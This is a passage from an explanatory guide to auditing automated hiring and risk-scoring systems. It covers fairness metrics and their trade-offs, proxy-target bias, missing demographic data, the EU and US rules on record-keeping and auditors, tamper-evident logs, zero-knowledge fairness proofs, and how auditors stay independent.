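FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that has the trait, such as the share of defendants who reoffend.

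The equation can be derived by counting. In a group of N people, Np will reoffend, and the system correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, so a precision of 80% means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by N(1 − p), the number of people who will not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

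If two groups have different base rates and a developer makes precision and the false negative rate equal for both, only the first term differs between the groups, so their false positive rates must differ too. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants faced a new charge, which makes the first term 1.06 and 0.65. Even with equal precision and false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been 63% higher for Black defendants. It was actually 91% higher, mainly because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

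An invented example from Napolitano illustrates the conflict. A hiring tool assesses 100 candidates who wear blue shoes, 50 of them qualified, and 100 who wear red shoes, 20 of them qualified. Suppose it recommends 80% of the qualified candidates and 10% of the unqualified candidates in each group.

| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
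| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The error rates are equal, but a third of the recommended red-shoe candidates are unqualified, compared with a ninth of the blue-shoe ones. An employer who noticed this might start to distrust recommendations of red-shoe candidates. To match the blue-shoe precision of 89% and still find the same 16 qualified red-shoe candidates, the tool could recommend only two unqualified ones instead of eight. The false positive rate for red-shoe candidates would then be 2.5%, a quarter of the rate for blue-shoe candidates. The tool can have equal error rates and equal precision only if it makes no mistakes or the base rates are equal.

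A tool that made no mistakes would score worse under the four-fifths rule than the tool in the table. The tool in the table recommends 45% of one group and 24% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.53. An error-free tool would recommend 50 blue-shoe and 20 red-shoe candidates, a ratio of 0.4. The employer can still defend such a disparity as job-related, but only with evidence about who is qualified.

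Napolitano concludes that there is no single right measure and that the choice depends on what kind of society people want. The law behind an audit usually narrows this choice, because it protects people against a particular loss. A claim of disparate impact in hiring starts from selection rates. If the complaint is that an agency investigates innocent people, the auditor needs the false positive rate. If people aren't receiving benefits they are entitled to, the auditor needs to know how many of them the system turns away. Calibration matters most when a judge or lender reads the score as a probability.

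COMPAS is a hard case because two of these descriptions fit it. Judges read the score as a probability, and a defendant who stayed in jail but would not have reoffended has a complaint about false positives. Equalising the false positive rates would also have required a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones, so two people with the same score would have been treated differently because of race. A US court would probably not allow that.

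The law is least helpful to an auditor when it only demands "fairness". Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer studied the word in four EU laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, and say in their abstract that its meaning as a legal term is unclear (Legal Theory Blog, *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026). Under such a law, an auditor should report several measures of fairness but write down before testing which one will decide the result. Otherwise the client can pick whichever measure the system passes.

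### When the target is wrong

An auditor who calculates an error rate assumes that the recorded outcomes are true. ProPublica counted defendants as having reoffended if they were charged with a new crime, which is not the same as committing one. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate how often Black defendants reoffend, and a risk score perfectly calibrated to those records can still overstate the danger they pose.

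The best-documented case of a wrong target comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients whose risk score was in the top 3%. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

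The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. It predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. However, the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

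To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures how far the original selection was from one based on illness, and retraining a hospital's software is unlikely to produce the same result. When the researchers trained their own models, the Black share of the top group was 14.1% for the model that predicted cost and 26.7% for the one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost and health, which removed 84% of the bias as they measured it.

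An auditor who tested only how well the original software predicted cost would have passed it, because those predictions were calibrated by race. The researchers found the fault because they also had a measure of illness, which was closer to the programme's purpose. The same mistake can occur with hiring tools. A developer may train one to predict which applicants the firm's recruiters shortlisted in the past, or which employees their managers rated highly. Either record may reflect past prejudice, which then becomes part of how the tool defines a qualified applicant. The auditor should find out exactly what the score predicts, compare that with the grounds on which the law allows the decision, and look for independent evidence of whether the two diverge more for one group than for another.

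### Missing demographic data

All of these comparisons require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Many organisations lack this information because they never asked, people declined to answer, or their records are inconsistent. An employer may even have avoided the question to look neutral.

Even a small amount of missing demographic data can greatly affect an impact ratio. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants knows the sex of only 900. It selected 162 of 540 known men and 79 of 360 known women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.73, the same as before. It also selected 27 of the 100 applicants whose sex it doesn't know. If those 27 were all men and the other 73 all women, the true ratio would be 0.55. If the 27 were all women and the 73 all men, women would have had a slightly higher selection rate than men. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the finding depends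 on assuming that people who skipped the question resemble those who answered it.

The best remedy is to ask applicants their ethnicity on a voluntary form that the recruiter never sees. The EU's AI Act lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Where asking is impossible, auditors sometimes infer ethnicity from surnames and postcodes. These guesses are less reliable for some people, such as Black applicants who live in mostly white areas. If the errors correlate with income, and income also affects the outcome, the estimated disparity can be too large or too small.

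A report on incomplete data has to give readers enough information to judge the result. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes nine disclosures for audits that compare several ways of reducing bias and recommend one:

1. every method the audit could have recommended;
2. the rule for choosing among them, including how much accuracy the auditor would give up and how ties are broken;
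3. which methods give identical predictions with the available data;
4. how often the result changes when the auditor repeats the whole audit with complete data;
5. how much demographic data is available, and how many records are unknown;
6. whether the gaps are random or affect some groups more;
7. disparities for combined groups, such as Black women, beside those for race and sex separately;
8. accuracy for the worst-served group, beside accuracy for everyone;
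9. which group that is, and how often it changes between repetitions.

The list comes from an experiment with US census survey data. Tomar set up four prediction tasks, such as predicting a person's income, and had an automated audit choose between an ordinary model and four ways of reducing bias. When he hid some or all of the race and sex labels, the audit's recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When he kept every label and repeated the audit with a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of cases. An auditor who published only the first figure would blame missing data for instability that occurs even when the data is complete.

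The disclosures about combined groups matter most to the people affected. One of the methods sets a different cut-off for each group to equalise error rates. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it either widened the gap between combined groups or lowered accuracy for the worst-served of them. This was mostly levelling down, in which a system becomes fairer by getting worse for everyone. Average accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, and so did accuracy for the worst-served combined group. However, few auditors would have recommended these versions. Among those that stayed within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy, the share with one of these harms was 61.7%, which Tomar could not distinguish from the 55.0% that random variation alone produced.

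The experiment is less reassuring about missing data than it appears, because it hid labels from the methods that needed them but used the true labels to measure the results. A real auditor with incomplete records wouldn't have those labels for either purpose. The repetitions also drew different samples of people, so 53.8% overstates the effect of randomness alone. The fourth disclosure is awkward in practice because an organisation can repeat the audit with complete data only for the people whose data it has, and they may differ from the rest. The fifth and sixth disclosures are the most useful for an ordinary hiring audit, and an auditor could add the two extreme ratios from the example above.

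### The EU's draft standard on bias

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't specify a measure or a threshold. The EU has left the details to technical standards. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume it complies with the matching part of the act. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is a draft.

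The standard was still a draft in early December 2026, so providers cannot yet rely on it for a presumption of compliance. In February, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafting committee hoped to send it to the Commission by 15 June. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed it as under development. Napolitano reports that it opened for public comment in October, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, dates the draft edition to November.

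As Napolitano describes the draft, a provider must first identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Before testing, it must choose a measure for each risk, justify the choice and set how much error it will tolerate. These decisions go into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The provider must show that the system is acceptable rather than presume it. The draft also states that a provider cannot optimise every measure at once.

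Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a provider from choosing the measure after seeing the results, but the provider still makes the choice. For most high-risk systems, no outside body checks that choice before the product goes on sale, and Napolitano notes that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. The woman with the career gap would have no right to know in advance which measure the hiring tool's developer had chosen.

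The draft's scope may be a bigger weakness. DIN summarises it as covering bias that is unwanted by the provider and deployer "according to their specification of the AI system". The health-care software was specified to predict costs, and it did so accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by looking at patients' actual health, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes, while it requires tests of the data and the output. A provider could probably follow the draft and still miss a wrong target, unless it had already listed the target as a risk.

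Objections to a draft standard may come too late to change its first edition. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write the standards, decided to speed up their work on AI. If the public enquiry on a fast-tracked draft goes well, they skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. The law firm CMS says that the fast-tracked drafts include those on datasets and bias, and reports critics' worry that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps weaken the principle of consensus. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

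A poor enquiry result delays a standard but doesn't necessarily stop it. The draft on quality management didn't win enough support in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. The final version was out by July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, about a year after the enquiry began. At the same pace, the bias standard would be ready around October 2027, leaving providers of hiring tools a few weeks to apply it before the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December.

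## Records and proofs that make a system auditable

An auditor can compare selection rates or error rates only if somebody recorded the decisions when they happened. For the hiring tool, that means recording who applied, what score each person received and whom the recruiter shortlisted. Gaps are hard to fill later. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig note in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability* that many data sets circulate with little documentation, which is very often impossible to add afterwards.

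### What must exist before the auditor arrives

| Record | What it contains | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design documents | The system's aim, what it predicts, how accurate it has to be | Does the score measure what the decision should depend on? |
| Data provenance | Where the training data came from, who labelled it, what the developer removed | Did a bias enter through the data? |
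| Version history | Each version, its dates and changes, and a stored copy | Which model made this decision, and did a later fix work? |
| Decision logs | Input, output, version and time for each case | What happened to this person, and do outcomes differ between groups? |
| Human overrides | Who saw the output, what they changed and why | Did the software or the recruiter reject her? |
| Complaints | Reports of errors and the firm's response | Did the firm know about a fault, and since when? |

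An auditor needs written records of both a system's purpose and the measure of its quality to notice when the two differ. Hauer and colleagues describe software that Austria tried out to predict which unemployed people were likely to stay unemployed. Its developer said the aim was to spend less on further training and get more people into work, but the measure of the software's quality was its number of correct predictions. Software can do well on that measure without helping anyone find a job.

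Hauer and colleagues ask who labelled each example in the data, how those people were trained and what happened when they disagreed. They also ask which records the developer deleted while cleaning the data. If the hiring tool's developer dropped every CV with an unexplained gap, the model learned almost nothing about parents who had returned to work. The cleaning code is often one short script, so it is easy to hand over. The history of a purchased data set can be expensive or impossible to obtain, because the seller may not want to share it.

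An auditor can learn less from source code than many people expect. A machine-learning system has two programs. One learns from data and produces a model, and the other applies that model to new cases. The first usually doesn't contain the settings, training data or quality measure that shaped the result, and with some methods even the order of the training examples changes the model. The second contains the finished model but not the reasons for it. Hauer and colleagues think that in most cases an auditor can do without either program and test the model by feeding it artificial cases.

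### Reconstructing one rejection

The applicant with the career gap might have these entries in a hypothetical log.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:14 | Application 412 arrives; the system stores the CV |
| 3 March, 09:15 | The software extracts nine years' experience and a 24-month gap |
| 17 March, 08:00 | Model version 4.2 gives a score of 61, rank 60 of 87 |
| 17 March, 10:32 | The recruiter opens the list, then the files ranked 1 to 15 |
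| 17 March, 11:25 | The recruiter picks ten applicants and rejects the other 77 in one action |
| 2 April, 16:40 | The applicant asks for a human review |

The auditor first compares the CV with the extracted data, in case the software misread a date. She then runs the data through version 4.2 and gets 61 again, which confirms that the log matches the model. Next she removes the gap and changes nothing else. The score rises to 74, which would have put the applicant twelfth. The recruiter opened every file down to the fifteenth, so without the gap the applicant's file would have been opened too, though she might still not have been interviewed. Nobody opened her file, so the employer can't argue that the recruiter found some other reason to reject her.

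Suppose the entry for 17 March records the score but not the version, and the vendor was rolling out version 4.3 that month. Version 4.3 gives the applicant 70 with or without the gap, so it can't have produced the 61. If the vendor still has version 4.2, the auditor can run all 87 applications through it and check whether every score matches. The wrong version is very unlikely to match all 87 scores, so a full match would let her identify the version without the missing number, though the check takes extra time.

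If the vendor has deleted version 4.2, the auditor knows only that an older model produced the score. If the vendor says that this model ignored career gaps, nobody can check. She can still calculate selection rates for men and women from the log, but she cannot explain this rejection. A version number is therefore of little use unless the vendor also keeps the model. A tool built on a language model may score the same CV differently on two runs, so the log also needs the exact instructions and settings, and the auditor has to compare many runs.

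### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records from providers of high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording. Before sale, the provider must write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the system complies, and keep it up to date. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

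The system must also log events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to the act, says there is no specific guidance on what data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

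No such list exists for hiring tools. The act probably requires their logs to include the model version by implication, since a provider could hardly identify a substantial modification from a log that omitted it. Whether the logs must also include the recruiter's actions is less clear, since those may take place in the employer's own software.

| Law | Records | Who keeps them | Minimum period |
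|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical and quality-management documents | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on sale or into use |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, if they control them | Six months |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Version identifiers, changelogs, update notices | Developer | Three years after creating the record |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance | Deployer | Three years after the decision |

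The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. The act also requires the period to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which should mean longer for hiring, but a firm that keeps logs for only six months may argue that it has complied. An auditor who arrives a year after an applicant's rejection could then find complete design documents but no record of the decision. The act would have required the Dutch benefits office to document how it trained its model, which it failed to do before March 2016. But it would not clearly have required the office to log its staff's searches by nationality, because staff ran those outside the model.

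The act also requires a quality-management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, data management, modifications and record-keeping. The EU cited the standard for such systems, EN 18286, in its Official Journal in October 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard contains requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining one in any sector. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the 2025 draft as turning the act's general duty into documentation and evidence controls that a firm can implement and audit.

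The standard lets an auditor compare a provider's practice with the provider's own procedure, for instance by asking who approved version 4.2 and on the basis of which test results. It applies to organisations that provide AI systems, so it does not cover an employer that only uses the hiring tool. Even a provider with an excellent procedure can lose records, such as the log for a particular week.

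In Colorado, the developer's records must include version identifiers and changelogs, while the deployer's records only "may include" them. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for the version number, but the deployer has to provide it only if one exists and the developer has supplied it. The two retention periods start at different times. If a developer creates its records for a version in February 2027 and an employer uses that version to reject someone in January 2030, the developer may delete those records in February 2030, but the employer has to keep its own until January 2033. The Colorado General Assembly did not expressly require a log entry for each decision or a stored copy of each model.

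Neither law expressly requires a firm to protect its logs against its own staff. The AI Act requires providers to make systems resilient against "unauthorised third parties", but this does not cover a database administrator at the firm, who has authorised access and could delete an embarrassing entry. A firm that gives an authority false records can be fined, but only if the authority discovers that they are false.

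### Checking that the evidence is genuine

An auditor can rank evidence by who could have altered it without anyone finding out. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose four grades:

- **Grade 0:** the system's own account of what it did.
- **Grade 1:** logs that the provider controls. The system can't change them, but the provider can.
- **Grade 2:** tamper-evident logs with an outside witness. Anyone who changes an entry after recording it leaves a detectable mismatch.
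- **Grade 3:** records from attested execution, in which protected hardware vouches for the program that ran. This also guards against records that were false from the start.

The scale is designed for AI agents that act with little supervision. Its designers think a program that scores applications for a human needs only a conventional audit. The grades still apply to such a program's logs, most of which are probably grade 1.

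A tamper-evident log relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, an employer who changes an applicant's score from 61 to 51 has to recalculate every later fingerprint. That takes seconds, so the chain alone proves little. But if the employer sent the latest fingerprint to an outsider every evening, the recalculated chain won't match the fingerprints the outsider holds. A Merkle tree makes large logs practical to check by combining fingerprints in pairs until a single one remains. With a million entries, it takes only about 20 fingerprints to show that a particular entry belongs to the log.

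These methods reveal a deletion but can't restore the deleted entry. They also don't show that the log was complete to begin with. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that took fingerprints of web pages at 3,413 addresses. The company excluded 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page, and at 74 of these the software had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. The fingerprints were correct but covered incomplete pages. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the recording finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why.

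To check that a log is complete, an auditor needs a count from someone other than whoever keeps the log. If the vendor charges per application and billed the employer for 1,000, a log with 980 entries is missing 20. Even if the totals match, entries may have been edited. In the same web study, 294 of the 298 pages whose content changed kept the same length, so a check on length would have missed nearly all the changes.

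The auditor must also establish that the model she tested is the one that makes the decisions. A firm can show her behaviour that differs from how its system ordinarily works, and researchers have run experiments on detecting this. As a simple precaution, she can take the model file's fingerprint at the start of the audit and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the production server. If the firm's own staff report the second fingerprint, the comparison is only grade 1 evidence.

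A stronger check is for the auditor to pick logged decisions at random, run their stored inputs through the audited model and compare the results with the logged scores. If another version of the model produced 5% of the logged scores, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. Detecting a 1% share with the same confidence would require a sample of about 300. This assumes that the other version gives different scores and that the log is genuine. Notices kept by rejected applicants can help verify the log if they state the applicant's score or the model version.

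### Zero-knowledge proofs of fairness

A vendor may refuse to let the auditor see its model at all. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, explain the method with an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. For the hiring tool, it would work as follows:

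1. The vendor publishes a commitment to its model, a string that it calculates from the model and a secret random number.
2. The auditor supplies a set of test applications.
3. The vendor runs the committed model on them and produces a proof of the agreed statement, for example that the impact ratio for women is at least 0.8.
4. The auditor checks the proof and learns only that the statement is true.
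5. When the tool later scores a real applicant, the vendor supplies a proof that the committed model calculated the score from her data.

The commitment must reveal nothing about the model, and the vendor must not be able to present a different model that matches it. The random number keeps the model secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains that part of a model may have so few plausible values that, without the random number, an auditor could guess one, calculate its commitment and see whether it matched.

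Researchers have extended the idea from a model's answers to its training. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes a way to prove that a model was trained on a committed data set using XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and model, proves that the model was trained on that data, and can later answer an auditor's questions with further proofs. The survey also describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a developer trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. *zkLLMPoT* applies proofs of training to language models, but it isn't about fairness.

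The main drawback of these proofs is the computation they require. The vendor has to turn each step of the model's arithmetic into something the auditor can check, which takes far more work than running the model, and the work grows with the model's size. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* presents proofs of training as early prototypes, so an auditor planning a review now can't count on a vendor being able to produce one.

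A valid proof covers only the statement the two sides agreed on. It will not reveal that they chose a poor measure of fairness or that the tool predicts the wrong thing. A pass at the 0.8 threshold also doesn't show whether the ratio was 0.81 or 1. Luck and colleagues add that a proof on a fixed test set does not establish how the model behaves on fresh data, so the test data must be new and independent of the model and its training data. The proof in step 5 shows which model scored an applicant, but not whether her data was correct or what the recruiter did with the score.

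Zero-knowledge proofs will probably matter least to regulators with the power to demand the model and its data. They could be more useful to an employer that buys a tool from a secretive vendor, or to an applicant who wants to check that the model that scored her is the one that was audited.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies often object that an audit would expose their trade secrets. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, explains that EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by its owner through reasonable steps. The protection has no time limit and can make even a simple decision tree a black box to outsiders.

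Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A competitor could copy a published model, and applicants who knew exactly how the hiring tool scored CVs could write theirs to suit it. But Söderlund also reports that companies have used secrecy to hide discrimination and carelessness, including unrepresentative data and programming faults. An auditor can't tell whether the secrecy is reasonable until somebody examines what is being withheld.

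The usual way to protect trade secrets in an audit is to show a trusted body everything it needs and legally require it to keep that information secret. The US legal scholar Frank Pasquale called this "qualified transparency". EU trade-secret law allows rules that require disclosure to public authorities in the public interest, and the AI Act contains such rules. Market surveillance authorities get full access to a provider's documentation and to the data it used for training, validation and testing. They can also inspect premises without warning. Everyone involved must protect confidential information, including source code.

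This largely answers the objection in the case of regulators, since a vendor's competitors learn nothing from the inspection. But the public then has to trust the regulator. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission was examining whether Google manipulated its search results to favour its own services. It closed the case despite a recommendation to sue and released only a short statement, so outsiders could not judge its reasons. The European Commission investigated similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. A trusted body should therefore publish its findings and reasoning even if it withholds the code, and it must be independent of both the company and political pressure.

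Söderlund also doubts that authorities will use their access enough, because they have a great deal to supervise and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A private auditor has no comparable right under the act and depends on a contract. Hauer and colleagues suggest that the company upload its code, with every major update, to a server that only a lawyer can open. This protects the secret and leaves the auditor a date-stamped copy outside the company's control. In Colorado, a developer or deployer that withholds a trade secret must say that it has withheld something. The rejected applicant then knows that her information is incomplete, but she can't tell whether the missing part matters.

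Privacy is a harder objection because the log holds personal data. The longer an employer keeps 87 CVs, the more people a leak or a curious employee could harm, and EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. That law takes precedence over the AI Act's retention period for logs. But an employer can use privacy as an excuse for deleting evidence, and the Dutch official who deleted the nationality queries cited data protection rules.

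The best protection against both problems is for the employer to set a deletion date before any dispute and suspend deletion if someone complains. Until that date, the employer can store names separately from application data and show auditors only the application data. If it mixes a secret random number into each log fingerprint, as in a commitment, it can later delete the CV and the number but keep the fingerprint. An auditor can still confirm that an entry existed on a certain date, but nobody can use the fingerprint to work out who applied.

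## Choosing an auditor and securing independence

Good records are of little use if the auditor who examines them risks losing future work by reporting bad news. Suppose the employer with the résumé-ranking tool pays a firm $50,000 to test it, and the firm finds that women reach the shortlist much less often than men. The fee doesn't depend on the result, but the employer decides who gets next year's contract. This can influence even an honest auditor, because she has to decide which measure to use, whether to combine several years of data and how to word the summary, and she could lean towards the client in each decision.

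### What independence requires

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead grade auditors by who controls them, just as they grade evidence by who could have altered it. An organisation that reviews itself gets the lowest grade. A second team in the same reporting line ranks higher, and a separate organisation paid by the company ranks higher still. To get the top grade, an auditor must be appointed and paid by someone other than the company and have enforceable rights of access.

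In most algorithmic audits described as "third-party", the audited company pays the auditor, so the AI Now Institute would class them as second-party. The American laws described below also use "third party" in this looser sense.

Control over an audit comes down to five decisions:

| Decision | Weaker arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company picks any firm it likes | A regulator appoints one |
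| Who pays | The company, with more work in prospect | A regulator, or a fund to which all companies contribute |
| Who sets the questions | The company, in the contract | The law, and the auditor can add more |
| Who may redact | The company, for any reason | The company proposes cuts on listed grounds and someone else decides |
| Who publishes | The company, if it wishes | The auditor or a regulator, by a fixed date |

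A weak arrangement in one row can undo strong ones in the others. If a regulator appoints and pays the auditor but the company writes the questions, the company can leave out the one about career gaps. The stronger arrangements also have drawbacks. A regulator may appoint someone who knows little about hiring software, and a common fund makes firms with simple tools subsidise audits of complicated ones.

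Some AI companies have proposed fairly strong audit terms for themselves. *SB 813* (2026), a California bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a framework that the AI developer Anthropic released in June 2026. Under this framework, an outside evaluator would see a developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish criticism freely. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

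An employer that chooses and pays its own auditor can still give up some control in the contract:

- The fee is fixed, and no instalment depends on the findings.
- The auditor sells the employer no other services during the audit or for a year afterwards.
- The auditor can follow evidence beyond the agreed questions.
- The employer can correct factual errors and ask for cuts, but the report lists each cut with its reason.
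- If either side ends the audit early, the auditor can say so in public.

Without the last term, an employer could cancel an audit that was going badly and hire another firm.

Supporters of paid audits often rely on reputation to keep auditors honest. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The market can punish a bad auditor severely, but Andersen's collapse came after investors had relied on the accounts, and it depended on someone discovering the fraud. A rejected job applicant is much less likely to discover that an audit of a hiring system was poor.

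### When the auditor relies on the same AI

An auditor may use AI herself, for instance to search 10,000 machine-written CV summaries for loaded phrases such as "overqualified". If her software runs on the same language model as the hiring tool, it may overlook the same problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit on shared technology as well as on control and evidence, and the lowest of the three grades counts for the whole audit. For two AI systems that each miss a fault with probability p, the chance that both miss it is:

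P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose the vendor's automated checker and the auditor's software each miss one fault in five. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults escape both. If ρ is 0.5, 12% escape. If ρ is 1, 20% escape, because the auditor's software catches only the faults that the vendor's checker already catches.

Running more copies doesn't help much. In the same model, n checkers with equal pairwise correlation ρ are worth only n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten checkers are worth 1.8, and adding more never raises that above two. Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem either, since Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. The simplest remedy is for a person to read a random sample of the summaries,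 although people and software may still find the same cases difficult.

### California's two laws on AI auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state give some of them an additional designation. The Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

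The agency must set up the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, defines such an audit as one of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law.

A firm that examines how an employer handles applicants' requests for human review would probably be conducting a covered audit if state law requires that procedure. A statistician who only calculates the hiring tool's impact ratio may not be conducting one, because she measures the tool's results rather than the employer's controls. An earlier version of SB 813 defined covered audits by whether the AI system met legal requirements, a definition better suited to testing.

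Read literally, the ban could also cover an employer's own compliance team, because it applies to any "person". But that team could not join the register, which is for auditors who assess systems on behalf of someone else. The agency can issue regulations and will presumably settle the point before 2029.

To register, an auditor must list its certifications and the California laws it audits against. It must also provide a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and the basis for any claims of accuracy. It does not have to pass an examination or show a minimum level of experience. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

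The independence rules mostly concern conflicts of interest:

- An auditor must not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie.
- It cannot evaluate a system or procedure that it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- It cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee.
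- The people conducting the audit cannot seek or negotiate a job with the client while they are working on it.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, auditors could start negotiating a job with the client the day after they finish the audit. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

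The auditor gives the client a report, which must cover the results, possible remedies for each deficiency, and the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in evidence or access. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for ten years. However, AB 1405, as CalMatters reproduces it, does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. A regulator or a rejected applicant might find the limitations section the most useful part, but the act gives neither of them a right to read it.

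SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency designates for its expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. The agency must write the application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, can manage conflicts of interest and is free from the client's control. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as misleading statements, missing documentation or cybersecurity lapses.

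An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but the hope of repeat business could still influence the IVO. Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that could affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The report does not have to include findings about particular clients.

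In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary. SB 813 expressly does not require a company to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit before using AI in California. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives a company some reason to buy an audit, but neither law requires the employer in the running example to do so.

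### The dispute over the California laws

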